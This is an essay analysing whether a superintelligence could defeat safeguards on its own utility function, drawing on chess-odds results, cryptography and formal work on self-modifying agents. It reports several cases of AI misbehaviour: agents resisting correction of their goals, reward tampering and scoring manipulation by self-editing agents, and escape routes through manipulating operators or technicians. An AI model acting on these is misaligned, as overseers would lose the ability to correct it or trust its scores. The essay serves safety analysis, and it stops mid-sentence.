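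The humans sometimes win. Kaufman reports in the same thread as Restrepo that Levy Rozman, who holds the lower title of International Master, beat the queenless engine by three games to two, with five minutes per player and three extra seconds per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest with a slightly smaller handicap, in which the engine gave up its queen and its opponent gave up a knight. Several grandmasters tried to win more games than they lost, but only Jeffery Xiong, one of the best fast players in the world, succeeded, by 20 points to 14.

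Time makes a great difference. These estimates from April 2025 give the rating that a human needed in order to break even against the queenless engine:

| Minutes per player | Break-even rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,850 |
| 2 | 2,550 |
| 3 | 2,450 |
| 5 | 2,350 |
| 10 | 2,200 |

Serious tournament games last much longer. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games in which the engine gave up a rook and the humans had 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds per move. The engine won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2,166, so it performed like a player rated 2,321. In blitz games at the same odds against leading grandmasters, it had performed at 2,909, about 600 points higher.

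According to the same report, a human needs a rating of roughly 2,400, close to International Master level, to break even with the queenless engine in blitz. If slow play lowers that figure by 600 points too, the engine would perform at about 1,800 in a tournament game, and a grandmaster rated 2,500 should score about 98 per cent against it. This extrapolates from rook odds to queen odds, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, the forum estimate seems to have been badly wrong about fast games and may be roughly right about slow ones.

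Removing the queen gives the human a position that a perfect player would surely win. The engine can't change that, but it can make the position so complicated that the human goes wrong. In Jerusalem, nobody who beat the engine had an accuracy score below 97 per cent, and the engine won with complex tactics that masters can usually spot if they have enough time. A participant in the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge* objects that blitz proves nothing, because it is too easy to make silly mistakes. That is a fair complaint about blitz as a test of chess, but the mistakes make the results relevant to barriers, because the engine can win only if the human makes them.

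If a safeguard requires people to make hundreds of good decisions quickly, as in a game of blitz chess, a superintelligence might well defeat it even from a very bad starting position. But if the safeguard requires no decisions, there are no mistakes for the machine to exploit. For example, a chess engine that had to start with only its king could never win a game against anyone, however much it trained, because a lone king cannot give check.

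The forum estimate's failure also gives some support to the argument from unforeseen strategies. The estimate subtracted the value of a queen from the engine's skill as if that skill were fixed, and didn't allow for engines that would learn to exploit human weaknesses. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, nobody imagined when it began that its engines would beat grandmasters at rook odds by such margins. If experts can misjudge how large a disadvantage intelligence can overcome in a game with known rules, designers should leave a generous margin when they make similar estimates elsewhere.

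### Finding a flaw, using it and acting in time

A defender of the premise might say that real barriers are never as clear-cut as a lone king. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, a paper by Hendrik Luuk, calls this the universal exploitability premise, which holds that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw that leads to critical authority and that a superintelligence will find it. Luuk accepts that if the exploitability premise is true, safeguards that restrict what a machine can do are ultimately futile, and we can rely only on giving it the right goals. But he denies that the premise follows from superintelligence. To get past a barrier quickly, a machine has to find a flaw, have the information and the means to exploit it, and act before anyone responds. Whether it can do each depends on how people have built the particular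 system.

Suppose the software that controls a vault has a flaw, and the machine inside has a 90 per cent chance of finding it. If it does, there is a 20 per cent chance that it has a connection through which to use the flaw, and if it has one, a 50 per cent chance that it can do so before the guards notice. The chance that it gets out this way is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 9 per cent. More intelligence would probably raise some of these figures. But if the machine has no connection to the software, it may understand the flaw perfectly and still be unable to use it.

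The reply works less well against Menezes, who sets no deadline, than against the people Luuk has in mind, who expect an AI to take control within minutes or weeks. If people don't notice a flaw for twenty years, a machine that needs ten years to exploit it will still succeed, provided that it can find the flaw and has the means to use it. The universal exploitability premise also covers only complex systems, and designers can sometimes make a barrier simple enough to verify formally.

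Luuk's separation of knowledge from intelligence also weakens the analogy with the air conditioner. People in the twentieth century could build air conditioners because they had inherited the results of a thousand more years of observation and experiment than people in the tenth, not because they were more intelligent by nature. Luuk makes a similar point about Archimedes, who could probably reason about as well as Einstein but didn't discover relativity because he lacked the mathematics and experimental results that Einstein could draw on. A superintelligence will have roughly the knowledge of its own time when engineers first switch it on, and it may have to do slow experiments to get more.

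The philosophical question is how much a superintelligence could learn by reasoning alone. Luuk notes that Bostrom thinks it could infer a great deal from very little evidence, but replies that people learned that such inferences were correct only by testing them. Physicists, for example, predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012. Luuk is right, but a machine trying to get past a barrier may not need to know beforehand that its plan will work. If failure would do it little harm, it can try the plan to find out.

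Luuk also tries to calculate how much faster intelligence can make a search. An agent faces a pool of hypotheses, a share r of which are productive, and tests one at a time. With probability b it picks the best productive hypothesis, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of picking a productive one is therefore b + (1 − b)r. If b1 is the skill of the more intelligent agent and b2 that of the less intelligent one, the first agent finds productive hypotheses faster by a factor of

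M = [b1 + (1 − b1)r] / [b2 + (1 − b2)r].

Suppose b1 is 0.9, b2 is 0.1 and one hypothesis in ten is productive. Then M = 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8. If each test takes a week, the less intelligent agent needs just over five weeks on average to find a productive hypothesis, and the more intelligent one needs just over one. When half the hypotheses are productive, M is only about 1.7, because a random guess is right half the time. As productive hypotheses become rarer, M approaches but never exceeds b1/b2, which is 9 here.

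Luuk ran simulations in which agents worked through a hundred linked hypotheses and many useless ones. When tests were quick, an agent with a skill of 0.9 finished 8.6 times as fast as one with a skill of 0.1. When ten of the most important hypotheses required a long wait for authorisation, it finished 2.8 times as fast. An agent with perfect skill was never more than 12 per cent faster than the 0.9 agent.

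These results illustrate the model but provide little independent evidence for it, because much of the conclusion follows from its assumptions. Skill is a probability, so it can't go above 1, and an agent that already picks well 90 per cent of the time can hardly improve. The limit of 9 comes from giving the less intelligent agent a skill of 0.1, and a skill of 0.001 would raise it to 900. Each test also takes the same time for every agent, although a superintelligence might invent a faster kind of test. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation doesn't capture this possibility.

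For barriers, the most important assumption is that both agents choose from the same pool. Strong uncontainability is about strategies that would never appear in the human's pool, just as the air conditioner didn't appear in the tenth century's. We can't use the formula to work out how likely it is that such strategies exist, or whether a given barrier has a flaw. If a barrier has none, no hypothesis is productive, and both agents will search forever.

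### Ciphers and their assumptions

The limits that Luuk describes are weakest where a machine can test an idea by thinking or calculating alone, as it can in much of cryptography. A cipher is a barrier against reading a message, and a digital signature is one against forging it. Experts attack each other's designs for years before anyone relies on them, so cryptography provides some of the best evidence of how well human barriers withstand skilled attack.

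That evidence supports both sides. SIKE, a system for sharing secret keys, was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. Its designers submitted it in 2017, and for almost five years nobody found a serious weakness. In 2022, the mathematicians Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that, using a single processor core, broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour and the largest in less than a day. Years of expert review had not been enough to show that the system was secure.

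By contrast, a claimed advance against lattice cryptography failed. These systems rely on problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm that seemed to solve some of these problems far faster than anyone had thought possible. About eight days later, other researchers found a bug in it that Chen couldn't repair. That August, the US standards agency, NIST, published two lattice-based standards, FIPS 203 and FIPS 204.

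Good experts had examined SIKE for years before one new idea broke it. Chen's algorithm looked like a way through another barrier but turned out not to be one. The attackers in both cases were human, so neither case settles what a superintelligence could do. It is also unknown whether, or when, the lattice standards will be broken.

We can't say which because ciphers of this kind rest on the unproved assumption that there is no fast way to solve a certain mathematical problem. Cryptographers believe this mainly because many clever people have looked for a fast method and failed. Their failure is much weaker evidence that a far more intelligent searcher would fail too.

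One cipher doesn't need this assumption. In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that the one-time pad is perfectly secure, however intelligent the attacker is and however much computing power they have. The sender and receiver share a key, which is a random string of letters as long as the message. To encrypt each letter, the sender uses the matching letter of the key to decide how many places to move it forward through the alphabet (0 for A, 1 for B, and so on), going back to A after Z.

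Suppose that an attacker intercepts the letters BLC. If the key was DHK, the message was YES. If the key was OLE, the message was NAY. There are 17,576 possible three-letter keys, and each turns BLC into a different three-letter message, so every message of that length is possible. Because the sender chose the key at random, every key is also equally likely. An attacker who thought beforehand that there was a 70 per cent chance of YES and a 30 per cent chance of NAY should think exactly the same after seeing BLC. In Shannon's terms, the probability of a message M, given the encrypted text C, is the same as it was before:

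P(M | C) = P(M).

A superintelligence can learn only the message's length from the encrypted text, because the text contains no other information about the message. The proof doesn't depend on a list of attack methods, so it applies even to methods that no human could understand. A superintelligence might still guess the message from other evidence, such as what the sender did next.

But the proof holds only if the key is random, as long as the message, kept secret and never reused. During the Second World War, the Soviet Union produced duplicate copies of some pages of its pads. American codebreakers noticed that different messages shared the same key and, over many years, read all or part of about 3,000 of them. Shannon's proof was still correct, because the Soviet messages didn't meet its conditions.

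A superintelligence facing a one-time pad would therefore look for a faulty source of random numbers, a copy of the key in someone's desk, or a clerk who could be talked into sending it, since it would have no reason to work on the mathematics. The same is true of other barriers that rest on a sound argument. Someone who takes a screwdriver to the fifteen puzzle makes one of the proof's assumptions false, and a technician who replaces a read-only chip does the same to a proof about the old one. Greater intelligence is a good reason to expect attacks of this kind, but their success depends on which assumptions the designer made and what it would take to make them false.

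Designers can sometimes remove the weakest assumptions behind a barrier. If the sender and receiver of an encrypted message destroy every copy of the key without having memorised it, an attacker can no longer get it by persuading a clerk or searching a desk. This is harder with a barrier around a machine's utility function. The sender and receiver can destroy a key once nobody needs to read the message again, but the machine has to keep using its utility function for as long as it runs, on hardware that somebody may be able to reach.

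## Would a system that could change its own goals want to?

A superintelligence that could change its own utility function would still need a reason to do so, just as codebreakers attack a cipher because they want to read the message. Intelligence alone doesn't give it one.

An AI with free access to its source code could change its goals, but it may have no motive to. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky 2006) makes this argument in response to people who expect a powerful AI to remove any constraint on it. Yudkowsky calls their mistake the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. In his example, someone reasons that more intelligent minds can bake larger cheesecakes, that a superintelligence could bake one the size of a city, and that the future will therefore be full of enormous cheesecakes. This reasoning leaves out whether the superintelligence would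 want to bake them. Yudkowsky also says he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people stay alive.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to protect that goal, so that its future self keeps pursuing it. The argument is similar to the one about Rudnick's seed AI, but more general. Omohundro calls this tendency to protect goals a drive, meaning that it will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

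Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, describes a chess robot that resists an attempt to make it care about draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. There are exceptions, though. A system that had become very poor might accept payment for changing its goals to promote a company's products, and one defeated in war might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. Suppose the chess robot expects to play 1,000 games of chess if people leave it alone, 500 if they add draughts, and none if they scrap it. Its present goal of playing chess gives it reason to refuse the change if it would otherwise be left alone, and to accept it if it would otherwise be scrapped.

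### The sliding-block puzzle

Menezes's argument needs a machine that would take the pill. To show that a superintelligence would, Menezes uses a smaller relative of the fifteen puzzle, with eight numbered tiles in a frame of nine spaces. The machine has to put the tiles in order, and its utility function scores each state S of the grid after n steps:

u(S) = 100 − n if the tiles are in order, and −n if they are not.

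Subtracting n discourages unnecessary moves. In Menezes's example, the tiles are two moves from being in order, so the highest possible score is 100 − 2 = 98. Menezes expects the machine to leave the tiles as they are and instead replace u with a function that scores every state as infinity.

Whether this is the best option depends on which function does the scoring. Suppose that rewriting the function takes one step, like sliding a tile:

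| Plan | Original function | Rewritten function | Whichever function is in place at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the tiles | 98 | ∞ | 98 |
| Rewrite the function and stop | −1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Order the tiles, then rewrite | 97 | ∞ | ∞ |

Under the original function, rewriting scores below 0, the score for never starting, because it uses a step and leaves the tiles out of order. The rewritten function gives all three plans the same score, so it provides no reason to rewrite either. Rewriting beats ordering the tiles only if the machine scores each plan by the function it would have at the end of that plan. Menezes scores the plans this way, comparing the 98 that the old function gives to ordering the tiles with the infinity that the new function gives to rewriting.

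The example works without infinity, since a constant of 99 would also beat 98. The machine's choice depends on whether it is trying to get the tiles in order or to get a high number out of whatever function it has. A dieter who adjusts the bathroom scales gets a lower reading without losing any weight, which counts as success only if the dieter wanted to see a low number. Someone could build a machine of either kind. One that orders the tiles and leaves its function alone still fits Menezes's definition of intelligence, because it is maximising the function it has.

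### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt and colleagues proved general results about this. In their model, an agent can make any change to itself at any time, so there are no barriers at all. They consider three kinds of agent, which all add up expected future scores but do so differently:

- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
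- An **ignorant** agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts its actions as if its present policy will always choose them, even after it has changed that policy.
- A **realistic** agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts its actions from the policy it would really have after the change.

More formally, let u_t be the utility function at time t, and let h_k be everything that has happened up to time k. The hedonistic agent maximises the expected value of

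the sum, over all k from t onwards, of γ^(k−t) × u_(k+1)(h_k).

The other two replace u_(k+1) with u_t. They differ from each other only in the policy they use to work out how likely each future is.

Consider the chess agent that can type a command to replace its utility function with the constant 1. Suppose that γ is 0.9, that good play earns an average of 0.6 per step, and that careless play earns 0.1. A steady score of s per step then adds up to s/(1 − 0.9), or 10s. The agents would value their options like this:

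| Agent | Keep the function | Replace it with 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replace it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keep it |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its utility function because it expects to be perfectly satisfied afterwards. Everitt and colleagues prove that switching to a function that always returns 1 is an optimal policy for this agent. The ignorant agent doesn't see that changing its function would make it stop trying to win, so it is indifferent to the change and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent sees that its future self would play carelessly, and it rejects the change because its current function still rewards winning.

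The proof about realistic agents works one step at a time. If an agent adopted a policy that would do worse, by its present function, in a situation it might face next, it would lower its expected total. An agent that chooses optimally therefore won't adopt such a policy, so it will also choose optimally at the next step, where the same reasoning applies. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster or changing what it would do in situations it will never reach.

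Hibbard had already proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain by it. Everitt and colleagues removed that condition, showing that a realistic agent never makes a change that matters, even if it chooses at random between equally good options.

They admit it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, because such agents are defined as maximising it. But this is enough to answer Menezes, who claims that rewriting the function is always optimal. It isn't optimal for a realistic agent, even when nothing prevents the agent from doing it.

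The result is only partly good news for designers. If they make a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they want the agent to learn better values over time, it may rewrite itself to stop learning them. The theorem assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would change it and how. It also covers only changes to the agent, so a realistic chess agent might leave its utility function alone but tamper with the chess program to make it report wins.

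### When the world can read and rewrite the agent

In two 2011 papers, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied agents modelled on AIXI, but dropped the assumption that the agent's program lies outside the world. One of the papers, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, lets the environment read the agent's code and introduces the "Simpleton Gambit", which offers the agent an extremely high reward for turning itself into a simpleton that can only ever repeat one default action. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains that an agent that maximises utility should accept if the reward really is larger than anything it could get otherwise. So an agent's existing goal may give it a good reason to destroy its own intelligence. But if the offer is false, an agent that accepts gets very little and can do nothing about it.

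Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, let the environment rewrite the code as well. They also gave the agent a "delusion box", a device that can change what reaches its senses. An agent that learns from rewards receives them through its senses, so it can set the box to show it the maximum reward of 1 for ever. Ring and Orseau calculate that it will do this, at the latest, once it thinks the probability that it has such a box is greater than

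1 / (2 − r),

where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.5, for example, the threshold is two thirds. Agents that pursue a goal defined by what they observe, or that try to predict what they will observe, use the box too. An agent that seeks knowledge doesn't use it consistently, because fake observations would teach it nothing about the world.

Using the box doesn't change the agent's program or its goal. It gives the agent a strong reason to protect its program, since a different program might not keep producing the rewards. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the only alternative program is a very simple one that makes the box show a reward of 0. They argue that the best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged.

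Menezes expects a machine that has found the perfect shortcut to become inert, because it needs to reach a score of infinity only once. Ring and Orseau's agent instead keeps defending itself, because it collects rewards over time and has to survive to keep collecting them. Everitt and colleagues similarly warn that a hedonistic agent might end up caring only about survival, though it might also not mind being switched off. So even if a superintelligence did cheat, it might stay active afterwards.

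### What trained systems want

Everitt and colleagues write down each agent's utility function, but developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters until it scores well on some measure of reward. The network might learn to value the reward signal itself. It would then want to take control of the signal, as Ring and Orseau's agent does, and might well want to rewrite the part of itself that produces the signal. If training usually had this result, Menezes's prediction would be much more plausible.

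Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives reasons to expect a different result. Many goals correlate with high reward during training, and a system may learn any of them. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it gave them a desire for food and sex rather than for genetic fitness. Learning where these desires came from hasn't changed them. Salib asks how many people would give up the goal of not starving if doing so guaranteed that their descendants would be 20 per cent more fertile.

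Salib also describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests. Each chest required a key, and there were always more chests than keys, so the AI learned to collect every key. When the researchers put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected them all, although half were useless. It had apparently learned to value keys at least as much as chests, and an agent like that has no particular reason to want control of the reward signal. Developers also tend to discard systems that show signs of tampering with their rewards, though Salib concedes that some might tamper without showing it. Experiments are needed to determine which goals a given training process produces.

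A trained network may not contain a utility function. Training uses the reward function to adjust the network, but the network need not compute that function afterwards. Salib notes that whatever goals the network has are spread across billions of parameters and are extremely difficult to interpret. This is a problem for Menezes's argument, because there may be no function to replace with infinity. It also makes the theorem about realistic agents harder to apply, since a network with several conflicting tendencies may not evaluate its plans by any single function.

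Yudkowsky's pill argument doesn't depend on a utility function, since people don't have one written down and would still refuse the pill. But people sometimes want to change what they want. Many smokers would gladly take a pill that stopped them wanting cigarettes, because that desire conflicts with their other goals. A machine with conflicting goals might likewise remove some of them, and its designers might not agree about which ones to remove.

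### Losing a goal by accident

An agent that wants to keep its goals may still lose them by mistake. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) show that the reassuring result about perfectly rational agents fails for agents with limited rationality. An agent that sometimes chooses an action that isn't the best one may turn itself into an agent that chooses slightly worse, which may do the same again, and its performance can deteriorate exponentially. They found that other imperfections, such as an inaccurate model of the environment, don't build up this way.

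Small risks of altering an agent's goals build up when it modifies itself repeatedly. If each change has an independent 1 per cent chance of altering its goals, the chance that its goals stay the same through 100 changes is about 37 per cent.

An agent could protect itself by demanding a proof before each change, as the Gödel machine does. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains why this is difficult. The agent has to reason about a successor that reasons much as it does. If its rules let it trust such reasoning too freely, they become inconsistent, and it may approve obviously bad changes. If the rules are too weak, it can't approve obviously good ones. The difficulty is related to Kurt Gödel's discovery that a sufficiently powerful, consistent system of mathematics can't prove its own consistency.

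Such accidents show that an agent can lose a goal it wants to keep. They don't support the idea that intelligence defeats barriers, though, because a more intelligent agent should make fewer mistakes. An agent that knew it might lose its goals would also have a reason to want a barrier around them. If its designers had stored its utility function in read-only memory, it might add a second copy and guard both. The designers and the machine, whom Menezes imagines as opponents, would both want to protect the function, at least until the designers decided to change it.

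### Better abilities, same goals

An agent that guards its goals may still want to change nearly everything else about itself. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any aim. Omohundro also lists self-improvement among the basic drives. Self-improvement is the most plausible motive for self-modification, and a realistic agent can have it. Such an agent might even remove a feature its designers wanted. For example, if they made it try random actions now and then so that it kept learning, it might delete this habit because random actions usually lower its expected score.

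Salib disagrees that AIs would want to improve themselves. In Salib's view, an AI has the same reasons to fear a more capable AI as people do, even if that AI is an improved version of itself. Suppose engineers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal into the shape of a paper clip. It then trains an improved version on the same reward function. The new version discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient, and learns to value casting. It makes many more paper clips, but it uses the available metal for casting, while the original AI wanted that metal to be bent.

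Giving a new version of an AI the same reward function doesn't give it the same goals. To copy its real goals, the AI would have to find them among its own parameters, which is one of the main problems human researchers face with AI.

Salib then asks in what order an AI would gain three abilities: recognising this danger, improving itself, and making sure that an improved version shares its goals. Recognising the danger seems easiest, because most people can understand the argument but few can advance the state of the art in AI. Making sure that the improved version shares its goals seems hardest, because it requires both building a capable system and getting its goals right. An AI that gained the abilities in this order would understand the danger before it could improve itself, and would wait until it could preserve its goals. Salib predicts that progress would then plateau for a time at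 roughly the human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

However, many improvements carry little risk of changing an agent's goals. An agent could move to faster processors, add memory, use a better search engine, or swap an algorithm for a faster one that provably gives the same results. It could also run copies of itself that delete themselves after finishing a task. Salib considers some of these options and replies that an AI might need to build a semiconductor factory to improve its hardware, and that people would probably notice this. Salib adds that a mind running much faster might develop different priorities, and that a copy whose goal is to bend metal *itself* would compete with the original for metal.

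These are real risks, but an AI that could rent computers wouldn't need a factory, and a modest increase in speed seems unlikely to change what it cares about. Small, safe improvements could also make it better at judging whether a larger one was safe. Salib's argument seems to give an AI good reason to avoid retraining itself from scratch, but not to avoid all self-improvement. The argument is weakest for a superintelligence, which might already know how to pass on its goals. Salib accepts that an AI with that knowledge could improve itself without fear.

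### Agents that edit their own code

Researchers have already built agents that improve their own programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in May 2025, takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but replaces proofs with tests. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system chooses an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent examines records of its performance on programming tasks, proposes an improvement and edits its own program to make it. The system tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

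After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which tests coding in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files and had learned to produce several solutions and choose between them. Scores rose less when the researchers removed either the archive or the agents' ability to change the program that did the editing.

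*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), by Maxime Robeyns, Martin Szummer and Laurence Aitchison, used a simpler method in which the best version so far edits the code to produce the next. The agent's score on a random sample of SWE-bench tasks rose from 17 to 53 per cent. Agents in such systems often reach a ceiling in the evaluations meant to guide their improvement. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) reports on work by Cambridge researchers with NVIDIA and Flower Labs on a method that lets agents continue past this point and may also reduce the amount of computing they need.

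In the two experiments from 2025, the agents changed their tools and methods, but the underlying language model stayed the same and the researchers decided what counted as success. Self-editing agents have sometimes raised their scores by tampering with the scoring instead of getting better at the tasks. But the experiments weren't designed to test whether an agent would change its own goals if it had the choice. The agents readily improved themselves, but this doesn't refute Salib, because researchers had told them to and the changes didn't involve retraining the model.

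The Darwin Gödel Machine is also hard to place in Menezes's division between designed and evolved systems. Menezes acknowledges that artificial evolution is a less clear case, because programs there persist by solving problems people have set. A version that gave itself a perfect score in private and stopped working would fail the researchers' tests and leave few descendants, if any. Selection would therefore work against the inertness Menezes predicts for as long as the researchers controlled the tests.

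### Does shaping a motive count as preventing?

In ordinary speech, we can prevent something without making it impossible. A school that persuades its pupils not to smoke has prevented some of them from smoking, even though they could still buy cigarettes. In this sense, designers who built a superintelligence that never wanted to change its goals would have prevented it from changing them. Rudnick would call this control insignificant because the machine might later change its mind, but we wouldn't say the school had failed just because its pupils might start smoking decades later.

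If shaping motives counts as preventing, Menezes has to show that every superintelligence will want to change itself, whatever its designers do. Greater intelligence no longer helps the argument, because a mind doesn't use its intelligence to escape a goal it wants to keep. The argument would have to rely on the sliding-block puzzle, which works only for a machine that scores its plans in a particular way. A realistic agent would be a counterexample, because it wouldn't want to change its goals. It would probably still want to improve its program, so the claim is more plausible for abilities than for goals.

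If stopping a machine means only putting barriers in its way, the arguments about motive don't refute the premise, since a machine may be able to defeat every barrier and never try. But then Menezes can't conclude from the premise that designed superintelligences end up inert. A designer who managed to give a realistic agent good goals would not need a barrier to stop it from replacing those goals, though a barrier might still be useful against accidents and other people.

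## What would a justified version of the claim have to show?

Menezes's premise could still be true without following from a definition or a theorem. But it would then need other support, and writers on AI disagree about which side has the burden of proof.

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) places the burden of proof on those who are optimistic about controlling AI. He says that researchers trying to control highly capable machines assume the problem is solvable, although nobody has rigorously shown that it is, even in principle. Most of the optimists he quotes offer only opinions. One of them, the researcher Tobias Baumann, puts the chance that people will successfully align advanced AI with its operators' goals at 90 per cent, or 80 per cent after taking other people's views into account.

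Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, places the burden of proof on those who call friendly AI impossible, because their claim covers every approach that anyone will ever think of. He compares it to announcing that nobody can build a heavier-than-air flying machine or fly to the Moon.

A single working barrier would refute the claim, but nobody has built one around a superintelligence. Nobody has a general argument that rules one out either, so we don't yet know whether any barrier can hold. We can't assume that a solution exists, but our failure to find one so far doesn't prove that there is none.

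Yampolskiy holds his own side to the same standard. He notes "the absence of proof or rigor" in statements that AI is uncontrollable, and his list of them includes Menezes's, with the words "by definition". Another is that superintelligences are by definition smarter than us, so we would not understand them and therefore could not control them. Even if we could not understand them, it wouldn't follow that we could not control them. For example, a prison guard can keep a chess grandmaster in a cell without understanding the grandmaster's games.

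The burden of proof also depends on what we are deciding. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, appeal to the precautionary principle and say that companies should have to show their AI products are safe. Drug regulators can likewise refuse a drug because its maker hasn't shown it is safe, but their refusal doesn't show that the drug is harmful. Similarly, a company may have a duty to act as if its barrier could fail, even though nobody knows that it will.

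Yudkowsky distinguishes two uses of the word "impossible". One refers to a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and the other means "I can't see any way to do that". In another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky describes what a proof that stable goals are impossible would have to show. It could show that an AI can't modify or copy itself while keeping its decision system knowably stable, with a low limit on the total chance of failure over many rounds of self-modification. Or it could show that nobody can knowably tie the AI's decisions to the consequences its programmers intended. Menezes's premise would need a similar proof about barriers.

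### A proof about perfect control

Yampolskiy tries to prove impossibility in the mathematical sense. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop, and describes four kinds of control:

- Under **explicit** control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under **implicit** control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under **aligned** control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
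- Under **delegated** control, it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it thinks the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Yampolskiy argues that explicit control fails because someone could give the order "Disobey!" A machine that obeys this order is disobeying, and one that disobeys it isn't under control either. Delegated control puts the machine in charge, so people no longer have control. The other two kinds of control trade some safety for some control. He concludes that nobody can have both safety and control with 100 per cent certainty.

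The paradox doesn't depend on intelligence, since even a toy robot that responds to spoken orders can't consistently obey "Disobey!" It also doesn't remove barriers to self-modification. A machine that can't rewrite a read-only chip still can't do so after hearing a paradoxical order.

Yampolskiy adds impossibility results from other fields, including one of Ashby's about regulators that work by correcting errors. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating only after the room has cooled a little. It can't keep the temperature perfectly constant, because then it would have no information about when to act. A monitor that waits for a machine to misbehave has the same weakness, and a superintelligence's first misdeed might be too serious to correct. This is a good reason not to rely on such monitors alone, but Ashby's result doesn't apply to a sealed chip, which doesn't work by correcting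 errors.

Yampolskiy considers anything less than certainty inadequate because "there is no such thing as partial safety" where human extinction is possible. But a barrier can hold without meeting this standard or Haider's standard of complete control.

### Filling in the blanks

A version of the premise that evidence could support would have this form:

System S, with access and resources A, will make change C to itself despite barrier B, within period T, with probability at least p.

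Menezes's version covers every superintelligence and every barrier, and doesn't specify the access, the period or the probability. Each blank needs its own kind of evidence:

| Blank | What to specify | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System | Its abilities and aims, and the number of copies | Tests of ability, and experiments on which goals training produces |
| Change | The goals, code or parameters that must stay the same | A specification precise enough for a program to check |
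| Barrier | The hardware, software and people that stand in the way | Designs, proofs and attempts by experts to break it |
| Access and resources | What it can connect to, whom it can talk to and how much computing it has | Audits of connections and permissions |
| Period | How long the barrier must last | Operating plans, and records of when similar barriers failed |
| Probability | How likely the change is | Repeated trials, or a proof that sets a limit |

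The system's aims matter as well as its abilities. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Everitt and Marcus Hutter say that control may be nearly impossible if the machine is both far more intelligent than people and trying to escape. They think people have a key advantage because people choose the machine's goals.

The answer can depend on how many systems there are. If 1,000 superintelligences each have an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past their barriers, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99.99 per cent. It is therefore much easier to show that *some* superintelligence will modify itself than that a particular one will. If one escape is enough for a disaster, this weaker claim may be the one that matters, but it doesn't support Menezes's prediction that every designed superintelligence will end up inert.

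The specification of the change has to include who may make it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a 2025 paper, deals with corrigibility, the property of remaining open to correction, shutdown or modification if something goes wrong. A barrier that blocked every change would stop the designers from fixing a mistake in the utility function, so they would probably want one that blocked only unauthorised changes. That is harder to build, because the machine might imitate or manipulate the people with authority. Rost describes it as an open question whether a system capable enough to resist correction can be corrigible.

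A barrier can also include more than the machine's hardware. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats control as a property of the whole arrangement of people and technology. An organisation may have the authority to shut a machine down but no acceptable way to keep essential services going without it. For example, a working off switch may be useless to a hospital that can't treat patients without the machine.

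Access matters for similar reasons. According to *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, a superintelligence that can manipulate people still has to get through the institutional and technical checks on what those people can do. If replacing a chip requires three people in different cities and a 30-day wait, persuading one technician isn't enough. The machine might be able to persuade all three, but it would have to reach each of them and avoid discovery for a month.

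### A version that engineers could test

One fully specified version of the claim is: "This AI system, which runs on an isolated computer and can exchange text with two operators, has at least a 10 per cent chance of changing its utility function within 30 days, even though that function is stored in 4,096 bytes of read-only memory."

Engineers could run the experiment 30 times and compare the bytes before and after each run. If the chance of a change were 10 per cent, and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no change in any of them would be

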